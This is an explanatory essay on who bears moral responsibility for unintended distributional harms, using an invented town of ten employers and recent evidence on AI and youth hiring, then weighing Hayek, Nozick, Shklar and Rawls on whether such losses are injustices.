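# Assigning moral responsibility for distributional harms that no one intended

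## Harm without intent, and the different things "responsible" can mean

A distributional harm is a worsening of some group's share of jobs, income or wealth. Governments and firms sometimes cause one on purpose, as when a law shuts a minority out of a trade. Often, though, nobody intends the harm. Employers, customers, investors and officials make decisions that are individually lawful and sensible but together leave a group worse off. It is hard to say who is responsible for that result, because "responsible" has several meanings, and a person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner, 2008) recounts how the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Joel Feinberg showed in the 1960s that writers on the subject often misunderstood one another because they used the word in different senses.

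An invented town helps to separate these meanings. Each of its ten employers has taken on one trainee every summer, enough for the ten young people who leave school each year. This year all ten employers separately decide to take nobody. A garage and a joinery have lost orders, and each could pay a trainee only by dismissing a skilled worker. An accountant has bought software that does the bookkeeping on which trainees used to learn. Six other firms have their own reasons. In one, the man who taught the trainees has retired, and in another, the experienced staff now work faster without a beginner. The hotel owner decides last, after hearing what the other nine are doing. She takes nobody because a refit leaves a trainee nothing to do until spring. In September, nobody in the town has lost a job, but the ten school-leavers who were about to start their first jobs have no work.

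The size of that loss depends on the baseline, meaning the situation we compare the actual distribution with. Compared with last summer, the school-leavers are ten places short. Suppose that in the next town, where trade fell just as much but no firm bought new software, places fell from ten to six. Against that baseline, the shortfall is six. If the standard is that every school-leaver should have either a job or a seat at the local college, and the college has three seats free, the shortfall is seven. Each figure is correct for its own baseline, so nobody can check a claim of harm that doesn't state which baseline it uses.

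### Four questions about one town

An employer is causally responsible for the result if its decision helped bring it about. All ten employers are causally responsible in this sense. If the garage had kept its place, for example, one more school-leaver would be at work. But this leaves most other questions about their responsibility open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but it may still be wrong to blame him.

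Blame is a second matter. To blame someone is to respond to what they did with resentment or reproach, and to hold that the response is deserved. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), an essay that shaped much of the later debate, P. F. Strawson observed that people react quite differently to an injury caused by accident than to the same injury caused by contempt or malice. On this view, blame depends on the quality of a person's will. The ten employers bore the school-leavers no ill will, though most gave them no thought.

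Liability means having to pay or accept some other sanction. It often accompanies blame, but the two can occur separately. Thompson (2017) points out in *Designing Responsibility* that a court can fine an organisation, and the fine can compensate and deter, whether or not the organisation can be morally guilty. None of the ten employers has broken a contract or a law, so at present none is liable. The town could still charge every employer a training levy without accusing any of them of wrongdoing.

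Forward-looking responsibility is the task of putting something right. People use the word this way when they say that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: the speaker means that the country ought to act, whoever started the war. In the town, the task might fall to the council or the college, neither of which closed a single traineeship. (Philosophers also give the name "forward-looking" to a theory of blame, held by Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart, on which the point of blaming people is to improve their future conduct. That is a view about what blame is for, and it assigns nobody a task.)

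Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, adds a duty to give reasons to the people one's actions affect. All ten employers could meet this duty, since each has a sensible answer for the school-leaver who asks why it has no place this year. But together those answers do not explain why there are no places at all.

*Hart on Responsibility* examines the four senses of responsibility that Hart listed: the responsibility that goes with a role, causal responsibility, liability, and the mental capacity to answer for oneself. Hart illustrated them with a drunken sea captain who loses his ship. All four apply to the captain, who had charge of the ship, wrecked it, was sane, and faced the court, whereas in the town they apply to different people or to nobody.

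### The conditions for blame

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), most accounts of blame require control over the action and knowledge of what one was doing. Two further conditions usually go unstated: there must be an agent, meaning someone able to act for reasons, and the agent must have done something wrong.

Each of the ten firms has an owner who makes his or her own decisions, so agency is no obstacle to holding the firms responsible individually. It is harder to treat the ten as a single agent, because they have never met, voted or agreed on a plan.

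The owners of the garage and the joinery seem to have had the least control, and they will say that they had no choice. Thompson advises against taking this literally. People who say it usually mean that they did not choose their range of options, like Aristotle's captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. They still chose within that range, and a fair judge asks which alternatives were realistic. The garage could have dismissed a mechanic to make room for a trainee, but that would only have moved the loss to someone else. All ten owners also had limited control over the overall outcome, because each decided about only one of the ten places.

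The accountant and the owners of the six other firms lacked some of the knowledge that blame seems to require. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, so that she falls and breaks her arm. To be open to blame, John would seem to need some awareness of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what may come of it, and what he could do instead. The seven owners knew that they were closing a traineeship and that they could have kept it. They did not know that everyone else was closing one too, and without that fact each decision looked like a small disappointment for one young person who would find something elsewhere. Ignorance of this kind normally excuses a person, but on most accounts it does not when the ignorance is itself the person's fault.

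The hotel owner had the knowledge and controlled her one trainee place, so if she escapes blame, it is because she did no wrong. Gardner distinguishes justifying an action from excusing it. Someone who justifies an action claims that it was right, all things considered, while someone who excuses it admits that it was not and explains how they came to do it. The owner can offer a justification, because a hotel need not employ a trainee for whom it has no work. Someone who wants to blame her has to name a duty that she broke. The most likely candidate is a duty to tell the council in June what she had heard, which has little to do with hiring.

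### Intending, foreseeing, and being able to foresee

If the hotel owner had instead closed her place because she wanted idle school-leavers in the town, whom she could hire in spring at lower pay, her act and its result would be the same. But the school-leavers would have something to resent, because their loss would be part of her plan. This difference matters greatly under the doctrine of double effect, an old principle in moral theology. It holds that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even when aiming at that harm would be wrong. Some philosophers, including Andrew Khoury, go further and argue that only the moral quality of a person's willing, never the outcome, can make that person blameworthy. By that standard, the scheming hotel owner is just as much to blame if her scheme fails, and ten employers with decent motives are not to blame however many young people go without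 work.

In the original story she foresaw the harm but did not intend it. Because she foresaw it, she cannot plead ignorance, and the harm is one of the things her reasons have to outweigh. Whether a refit outweighs it is open to argument, but she has to make that argument, unlike the joiner, who had no idea the harm would happen.

The accountant falls between them. Suppose she keeps the books of five of the other firms and has watched their training budgets disappear one by one without ever adding them up. She did not foresee the result, but she could have, which raises the question of negligence, a failure to take the care that one owed to others. Most writers ask whether the result was reasonably foreseeable, not whether the person actually foresaw it. They disagree about how much she had to be able to foresee. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas require a belief about exactly the kind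 of event that occurred, so John must have thought of a broken arm. John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini require only a belief that somebody might come to harm. Far more people meet the looser standard in a case like the town's, where anyone could guess that fewer traineeships are bad for the young but hardly anyone could guess that the number would reach zero.

An agent who did not know about a harm, and could not have known, is plausibly not to blame for it. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?*, a paper on another harm that accumulates from many separate acts, starts from this idea. Once the town has seen what happened this September, an employer who makes the same decision next summer can no longer plead ignorance.

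### Many hands, and machines that work as intended

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard, even in principle, to say which of them is morally responsible for the outcome. The usual responses assign responsibility to whoever is at the top or to the organization as a whole. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of moral responsibility. He proposed to keep judging individual officials by asking whether their actions were a cause of the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

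His later essay addresses the excuses that officials offer in reply, such as "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuse clears one official, it clears all the others too, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had there been no other acts sufficient to produce the same result. He also recommends describing outcomes narrowly, because it may be possible to find the person who skipped the usual precautions in drilling a well even when it is impossible to find the person who caused the environmental damage from the oil spill. He concedes that even after every official has received a fair share of blame, the damage is still out of proportion to the faults.

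The town is a harder case than Thompson's. The people in his cases work in organisations, with offices and superiors, and his disasters involve mistakes. An investigator who went through the ten hiring decisions might find no mistake in any of them, yet the entire harm would remain. Part of his remedy still applies. He would appoint particular people as independent, well-informed overseers, whose job is to watch a structure and get it changed, so that they can be blamed if they neglect it. A council that told one of its officers to count the trainee places every spring would be doing this on a small scale.

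Writers on AI often have a different problem in mind. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began with the familiar rule that the operator answers for what a machine does if it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it is flawed. The rule assigns responsibility to whoever has control, which the manufacturer transfers to the user through the operating manual. It breaks down for machines that learn. In one of his cases, an office tower's lift system adjusts itself to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the system had changed its own settings since delivery. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap because nobody had enough control over the machine's behaviour to answer for it. He held that society must either give up such machines,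 which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional concepts cannot bridge. Opponents, whom *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) labels deflationists, reply that existing institutions can absorb any remaining uncertainty.

Unlike the lift, the accountant's software in the town behaves as its maker said it would. It keeps the books correctly, and under Matthias's rule the accountant is responsible for what it does. But no one controls the ten firms' combined hiring, and no manual ever gave anyone that control, so more predictable software would not help the school-leavers. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed responsibility gap around AI always reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the responsibility of a collective. Even if that is right, the town shows that many hands can produce a harm when no machine has misbehaved.

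Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, uses the term more broadly, for any mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that fits our strong intuitions. A storm that destroys a house after everyone took reasonable precautions leaves no gap, because it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to answer for the loss. A standard example of a gap is the ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. The town does not fit neatly with either case. As with the storm, there was no sloppiness, but unlike storm damage, the town's loss consists of human decisions under rules that people can rewrite.

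### The order of the questions

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, compared US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do or assist with many tasks to their peers in less exposed occupations. They found that in June 2026 employment in the more exposed group was about 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the other group. The gap appears to come mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and the payroll data alone cannot establish how much of it AI caused.

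In a case like this, as in the town's, it helps to ask the questions in this order. Is there a harm, and against which baseline? Is it an injustice, or a loss that people can fairly have to bear? Who contributed to it? Was any contributor at fault? Did some group act as a single agent, so that the group may be at fault even if its members are not? Who must change the rules? Who pays? The order matters because no one is to blame for a loss that disappears under a defensible baseline, and there is little point in asking whether the accountant was careless until we know whether her decision mattered. The last two questions can be answered without finding anyone at fault. Iris Marion Young uses the term "structural injustice" for unjust disadvantage that many people produce while acting within accepted rules. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, hold that even people who cannot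 be blamed for such an injustice have some responsibility to address it.

One of two opposite mistakes is to find a scapegoat. In the town, that would be the hotel owner, because she alone knew, and she would be blamed for the loss of ten places when she closed only one. A scapegoat also lets everyone else feel comfortable. As *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* argues, responsibility is not a fixed quantity. Two assassins who each fire a fatal bullet at the same mayor, for example, are each fully responsible. Yet people tend to treat responsibility as fixed, and reduce one party's share once they find another party responsible.

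The opposite error is to conclude that, because no employer did wrong, nobody has to do anything. Thompson warns that blaming everybody has the same result: "If everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it." But who is to blame and who should act are separate questions. Whether or not any employer did wrong this summer, the council can pay for more seats at the college, or the ten employers can agree to take turns with a trainee.

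## Measuring the harm and how much of it AI caused

Anyone who says AI has cost young people jobs is claiming both that young people have fewer jobs than they would have on some stated baseline and that AI is the reason. The evidence for the loss is better than the evidence for its cause. In the invented town, both claims were easy to check because there were only ten employers and each could explain its decision. A national labour market has millions of employers, and economists have to infer what happened from records of who works where.

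### What the payroll records contain

The most detailed US evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records for a balanced panel, a fixed set of firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The panel covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. Fixing the set of firms prevents new ADP customers from looking like new jobs. It also leaves out firms that opened or closed in those years, but repeating the analysis with such firms included gave similar results.

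They then sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure. Their main measure uses ratings, produced with GPT-4, of how far language models could take over each task in a standard catalogue of occupations. Software developers, bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks rank high, while cleaners and manual labourers rank low. The rating describes the occupation, not the employer, so a bookkeeper counts as highly exposed even at a firm that has never bought an AI product. ADP removes firms' names from the data, so nobody can check which firms adopted AI.

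The study's 19% shortfall comes from comparing young workers' employment in more and less exposed occupations. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 1,000 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 890 at the end. If their number had grown by 10%, there would have been 1,100, so employment is 19% short. The gap of 210 jobs consists of 110 that were lost and 100 that would have been added.

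The shortfall grew more slowly than it seems from the study's successive headline figures. Earlier versions led with a 13% decline and then a 16% decline, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. On the simpler measure the economists now prefer, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

### Nineteen per cent short of what

The 19% is relative to a moving baseline, and the published figures also allow other comparisons.

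| Group | Compared with | Shortfall in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, exposed occupations | Its own level in November 2022 | 11% |
| Ages 22–25, exposed occupations | Growth of the same age group in less exposed occupations | 19% |
| Ages 22–25, exposed occupations | Growth of 35- to 49-year-olds in exposed occupations | about 19% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | Its own level in November 2022 | 2% |
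| Ages 22–25, all occupations | Growth of 35- to 40-year-olds, all occupations | about 12% |

Which row matters depends on the complaint. A computing graduate who wants to know why the trade her older colleagues entered is now closed to newcomers will look at the third row. A finance minister worried about youth unemployment will look at the fourth, which shows little harm.

A weakness of the relative baseline is that it can show a shortfall much larger than the fall in total employment. Of every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample in November 2022, about 570 were in exposed occupations and 430 in less exposed ones. By June 2026 the numbers were roughly 507 and 473. Exposed occupations had lost 63 young workers and the others had gained 43, so the total was down by 20, or 2%. But if exposed occupations had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have had about 120 more young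 workers than they did.

If all 43 of the extra workers in less exposed jobs would have taken exposed jobs had any been available, the comparison counts each of them twice, as a loss in exposed jobs and as growth in less exposed ones. The number of young people without a job because of the change is then closer to 20 than to 120. The rest have work, though perhaps not the work they trained for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between more and less exposed occupations. But a graduate who starts out in a care home because no firm would hire her as a bookkeeper has never switched, so that finding doesn't rule out this double counting. Whether she was harmed depends on whether the baseline is having any job or having a certain kind of job.

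### From exposure to cause

A gap between exposed and unexposed occupations does not show that AI caused it, because exposed jobs also pay more, need more schooling and are easier to do from home, among other differences. To trace the loss to AI, economists look for patterns that AI would produce and other causes would not.

Age is one such pattern. If demand for bookkeeping had simply collapsed, bookkeepers in their forties should have lost jobs too, but they did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at codified knowledge, which is found in textbooks and is most of what new graduates have to offer, but less good at the tacit knowledge that comes with practice.

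As another test, the economists compared occupations by how people use AI for their tasks. They used an index of requests to the AI model Claude, published by its maker, Anthropic. The index separates requests that hand a task over to the model from those in which the model helps a person do it. Where handing over was more common by one standard deviation (a usual measure of spread), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The effect was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero above 50. Using the model for help was not associated with such a decline. The losses were also steepest in the states with the most Claude use per person, at about 19% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

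This is good circumstantial evidence, because a general slump would not easily explain why the effect is concentrated in occupations where people delegate tasks to AI. But the economists themselves list several reasons for doubt.

Education is the most serious complication. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points and makes the estimate much less certain. If AI replaces exactly what colleges teach, this control removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. If graduates are struggling for a separate reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 points is better. The data do not show which explanation is right, and both may be partly right.

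In a longer panel that starts in 2018, the most exposed occupations pulled ahead of the least exposed early in the pandemic, by about 13 percentage points at the peak in mid-2020, and have since fallen back by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier gain, but anyone who measured from 2020 would blame AI for them. The other 17 took the exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic position relative to the least exposed, which is harder to dismiss as a return to normal. But the decline began more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

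The last doubt is how well the sample represents the country. ADP's clients in the panel are larger than average, with more manufacturers and fewer shops and restaurants. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 in the ADP panel. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is more than 20 points in both. They differ for education, health care and public administration, where exposed young workers did relatively well in the survey. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents.

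There is a solid case that young people have lost ground in office industries, but a weaker one for the headline claim that young workers exposed to AI have lost 19% across the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their estimates became more sensitive to technical choices once they accounted for overall changes in each firm's hiring, and they do not regard any single study as definitive.

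### The interest-rate explanation

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) reply to the version of the payroll study with the 16% figure and argue that the main cause is the US Federal Reserve. Both work at Google, which sells AI, so they have an interest in the answer, but anyone can check their argument.

Their main objection is about timing. In software engineering and customer service, the payroll study's main examples, almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023. For AI to have caused that early decline, firms would have had to test a new chatbot, rebuild their work around it and change their staffing within about six months. OpenAI did not offer a version of ChatGPT for companies until August 2023, and late that year fewer than 10% of large businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI in the following six months. The Federal Reserve had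 begun its steepest series of interest rate increases in forty years in March 2022, and advertised vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked that March and April.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain why a general hiring freeze would seem to target the young. If an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody joins or leaves for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size, because younger colleagues age into it. In support of this explanation, they found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel.

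Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that, according to earlier estimates, the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure, which does not fit this account. Controlling for this sensitivity barely changed their result. They concede that the estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss how higher rates affected software firms. They also point out that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked and started to fall. As for ageing, they found a similar divergence among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that need no degree, where the structure of hiring differs less between exposed and unexposed occupations.

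Each side is persuasive about a different period. Iscenko and Curto Millet are probably right that AI had little to do with the first months of the decline. Their case applies much less to the growth of the shortfall from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, most of which came after the data they examined. The ageing argument is correct but does not identify a cause. A hiring freeze shuts out young people and shrinks the youngest group whether the employer stopped hiring because of interest rates or software.

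Remote work is another possible explanation. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably after accounting for how much of an occupation's work people can do from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with the ADP records and still found a link with AI. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. The two explanations are hard to separate because a language model can often do the work that people can do entirely on a screen.

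The dispute matters for responsibility because each explanation points to different contributors. If interest rates did most of the damage, the main contributor is a central bank that acted deliberately to bring down inflation and could foresee that employers would hire less. AI companies would bear little responsibility. If AI did most of the damage, the contributors include those companies and thousands of employers. Iscenko and Curto Millet similarly argue that a policy based on the wrong diagnosis will be too narrow.

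### France and Canada

Other countries offer a partial check, since their interest rates, schools and employment laws differ. The pattern in France resembles the American one. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that since the end of 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations whose tasks AI can most easily do or assist with. Fewer contracts ended, too. Firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in their total number of employees.

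The French press presented the study's findings as larger-sounding numbers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* carried the headline that people aged 21 to 29 were getting 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations. Neither number is usable without a baseline. A shortfall of 75,000 contracts compared with 2022 is different from a shortfall compared with what less exposed occupations would lead us to expect. Missing contracts also don't equal missing jobs, because someone who does not get a permanent contract may get a temporary one. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), published a few months earlier by the French Treasury (DG Trésor), was more cautious. It concluded that studies could not yet determine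 AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and few firms had adopted it.

In Canada, by contrast, youth hiring fell less in the jobs where AI is most likely to replace workers than in jobs with low exposure to AI. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes a Statistics Canada study based on labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. The statisticians compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in the low-exposure jobs and from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs where AI is most likely to replace workers.

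If we apply the American method to these rates, the result changes sign. Hiring of young Canadians fell by about 6% in the vulnerable jobs and by more than 17% in the low-exposure jobs. Young people lost opportunities in both groups, but the loss was not greater where AI exposure was higher. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, pointed to tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth as other pressures, and said it was hard to tell how AI fitted in. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), also found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure.

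This does not refute the American result. The Canadian age band is much wider and includes teenagers working in shops and restaurants, whose troubles could hide a problem among new graduates. The statisticians also measured the hiring rate, whereas the 19% refers to the number of people employed. And the Bank of Canada has found that unemployed workers from highly exposed occupations are increasingly struggling to find a job. But if AI were already the main influence on youth hiring everywhere, the Canadian comparison should have shown some sign of it. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite similar evidence from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that employment of early-career workers had declined but that AI was not driving the decline.

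### Pay, income and wealth

A group can also lose through lower pay, though there is little sign of this so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found hardly any difference in base salary growth by age or exposure to AI. Average pay can mislead, because when a firm stops hiring beginners, its remaining young workers are more experienced and better paid. The economists therefore looked at new hires separately and found no clear relation between AI exposure and starting pay among the young ones. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations where AI exposure is high.

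The same two tests apply to wider claims that AI is moving income from workers to owners or concentrating wealth. The usual measure for income is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers in wages and benefits. In the United States it has drifted downwards since about 2000, and the richest households hold a larger share of wealth than they did around 1990. Both trends began long before ChatGPT. Economists have explained the fall in the labour share by older kinds of automation, foreign competition and the growing market power of large firms, among other causes, and they have no agreed estimate of how much AI has added. Evidence that it has added anything would have to include a break from the earlier trend. The fall in the labour share since 2000 is a loss for workers as a group, but AI cannot have caused most of it.

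The rise in technology share prices during the AI boom affects the distribution of wealth more directly, since only people who own shares gain. Whether that counts as a distributional harm again depends on the baseline, because someone with no shares has a smaller fraction of total wealth than before but may have just as much money.

### Jobs that nobody lost

The payroll records show that the American shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen in both exposed and unexposed occupations, and at least as much in the exposed ones. If firms had been replacing their junior staff with AI, that rate should have risen. The French evidence is consistent with this, as is an Irish government report, described by Gizmodo, which found that adjustments to AI had come mostly through hiring and entry. However, researchers in California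 found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

Responsibility is much harder to assign when a group has measurably lost jobs but no member can show that she lost one. Suppose 200 people apply to a firm that used to recruit ten graduates a year and now recruits eight. Two of the 192 rejected applicants would otherwise have been hired, but nobody, including the firm, knows which two. Each can claim only about a one-in-a-hundred chance of having been affected. If the firm had stopped recruiting altogether and never advertised, there would be no list of applicants at all.

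Workers who already have jobs may even have gained, if their employers have become less inclined to let people go. In the payroll data and in France, less hiring has come with fewer departures. This is probably partly because people are slow to resign when few firms are recruiting. But the pattern means that an employer can truthfully say it has dismissed nobody because of AI.

In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced that it would cut nearly half of its staff, saying that AI tools allowed a smaller company to do the work. The people who lost their jobs know who made the decision, when he made it and what reason he gave. They can dispute that reason, compare their severance terms and ask a lawyer whether the company followed the rules. Their loss can be measured against the jobs they had the day before, so no economist had to construct a baseline.

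Some employers have been just as open about not hiring. According to Gizmodo, the chief executives of Shopify and Duolingo have told their companies to turn to AI before hiring, and the global chairman of PwC said that, because of AI, the firm had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026. It is known who made PwC's decision, when, and how many jobs it involved, but no one could name the people it harmed, because they had not yet applied.

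Such public statements are weak evidence about causes, however. An employer that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to talk about AI because it makes job cuts sound like progress rather than a mistake. Gizmodo notes that companies that blamed AI for layoffs have faced accusations of using it as a scapegoat. Those accusations don't prove that any particular company did so, but the Canadian figures show how easily people could wrongly blame AI. The hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding was above 5% in 2020 and 2021, then fell to 2.5% in 2022 and 1.9% in 2026. The drop after 2022 looks like an effect of AI, but most of the fall from the peak came before ChatGPT, and Mehdi told CityNews that firms may have over-hired during the pandemic and then adjusted.

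A false explanation does not change who made the decision. If a chief executive cuts jobs because of a bad forecast and blames AI, the executive is still causally responsible for the cuts, and the company that made the AI is not. The executive has to answer for both the forecast and misleading the workers about why they lost their jobs.

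## Deciding whether the loss is an injustice

A person can lose something that matters to her without anyone wronging her. When the better of two candidates gets a job, the other may have wasted months of preparation, but she has no grounds for complaint against the winner or the employer. The young workers' loss may be the same kind of loss on a larger scale. In that case it is a misfortune, which others may want to relieve out of kindness, and no one has an injustice to answer for.

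The best-known argument that such losses are not injustices comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. He called it tragic when young people's best efforts to build a career fail, and he expected others to protest even when they could name nobody to blame. But he thought the protest made no sense as a claim about justice.

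### Hayek's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Only human conduct can be just or unjust. A state of affairs can be unjust only if someone is responsible for having caused it or for having let it happen.
2. In a market, each person's position results from the separate decisions of a great many people. Nobody intends or foresees that result for a particular person.
3. Society is not a further agent that could have decided otherwise. A government is an organisation and can act unjustly, but a society has no will of its own.
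4. No rules of individual conduct could produce a chosen distribution while leaving people free to decide what work to do, whom to hire and what to buy.

Hayek concludes that a market distribution is neither just nor unjust. He considers calling it unjust nonsense rather than false, like speaking of "a moral stone". He gives the example of a village where most people can make a living only by fishing. Being born there may be a misfortune, but he asks who has been unjust. By this reasoning, a school-leaver in the invented town could not say which of the ten employers had been unjust.

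Hayek also thought that undeserved disappointments are useful. People learn from wages and vacancies where others need their effort. If traineeships in bookkeeping disappear, next year's students learn from this year's disappointed ones that they should train for something else. An authority that protected the trainees from the loss would also suppress this information. He also held that everyone has to accept undeserved losses, because everyone in a market constantly receives equally undeserved benefits, such as cheaper goods.

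The philosopher Robert Nozick went further in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that a market outcome is just, rather than outside the reach of justice, provided that people came by their property justly and every later transfer was voluntary. In his example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up $250,000 richer, and nobody can complain, because the fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it that way. By the same reasoning, the ten employers were entitled to the wages they did not pay, and the school-leavers never owned the traineeships. Nozick also anticipated the objection that the losers had no real choice. He argued that other people's decisions often narrow a person's options, but do not wrong that person if those people had a right to make them.

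Hayek and Nozick therefore disagree about what a government may do. Tomasi explains in *Free Market Fairness* that orthodox libertarians hold that if property rights are unassailable, taxing people to bring about a preferred distribution is itself unjust. Hayek did not object to a minimum income for people who cannot earn enough, as long as the government provides it outside the market and on the same terms for everyone.

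John Stuart Mill had defended a similar position in *On Liberty* (1859), but on other grounds. He wrote that whoever succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination gains from the disappointment of others. In his view, society gives the losers no legal or moral right to be spared this disappointment unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery. (The law takes much the same view of business lost to a fair competitor.) Mill's reason is that competition serves the general interest, so his conclusion holds only where leaving competition alone does more good than harm.

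Nozick's conclusion, too, holds only if the starting point was just, and he admitted that past theft and fraud call for rectification. Writers and publishers have sued AI companies for training models on their work without permission. If they are right, at least one step toward the present distribution was unjust. That would give the writers a claim, but it would do little for a trainee bookkeeper.

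### Keeping the rules is also conduct

Hayek's own wording allows a reply. By his first premise, a state of affairs can be unjust if someone is responsible for "allowing it to come about". He also describes the market as a procedure whose rules "we consent to retain, and agree to enforce", and retaining and enforcing rules are things that people do. Legislatures set, and can change, taxes on wages, rules on dismissing staff and spending on apprenticeships. If they keep a rule that predictably leaves some people badly off when another rule would have served as well, their decision can be unjust.

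People can foresee what kinds of people will lose without knowing which individuals will, which weakens Hayek's possible answer that nobody foresaw who would lose. Nobody could have known in 2022 that one particular student would fail to find work in 2026, but anyone could have known that a hiring slowdown mostly hurts people who have not yet been hired. The political philosopher Raymond Plant made foreseeability central to his reply to Hayek. If we know that people who enter the market with little will tend to leave it with little, and we could arrange things otherwise, we share responsibility for the result even though we never intended it.

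Plant also argued that injustice can lie in the response to an outcome as well as in its cause. Judith Shklar developed this idea in *The Faces of Injustice* (1990). People don't cause earthquakes, but they approve the buildings that collapse and decide how quickly help arrives. She held that the line between misfortune and injustice moves with what people are able to prevent. Officials and citizens who ignore suffering they could have prevented or relieved commit what she called passive injustice. A possible answer to Hayek's question about the fishing village is therefore that a government acted unjustly if it could have built a road to the next town and neglected to.

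John Rawls's reply also covers cases in which every transaction was fair. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he applied principles of justice to the "basic structure", the way a society's main institutions fit together and divide the advantages of cooperation. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel 2022) gives two reasons for singling out these institutions. The institutions profoundly affect people's chances in life, and without regulation, many individual choices would together produce inequalities that threaten people's equal standing. Someone may become so badly off that she has to accept whatever terms the powerful offer her, and her consent to the next transaction then means little. This is also an answer to Nozick. His basketball fans know what they are paying for, but they do not decide, and may not even consider, how a long series of such payments will affect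 people who took no part in them.

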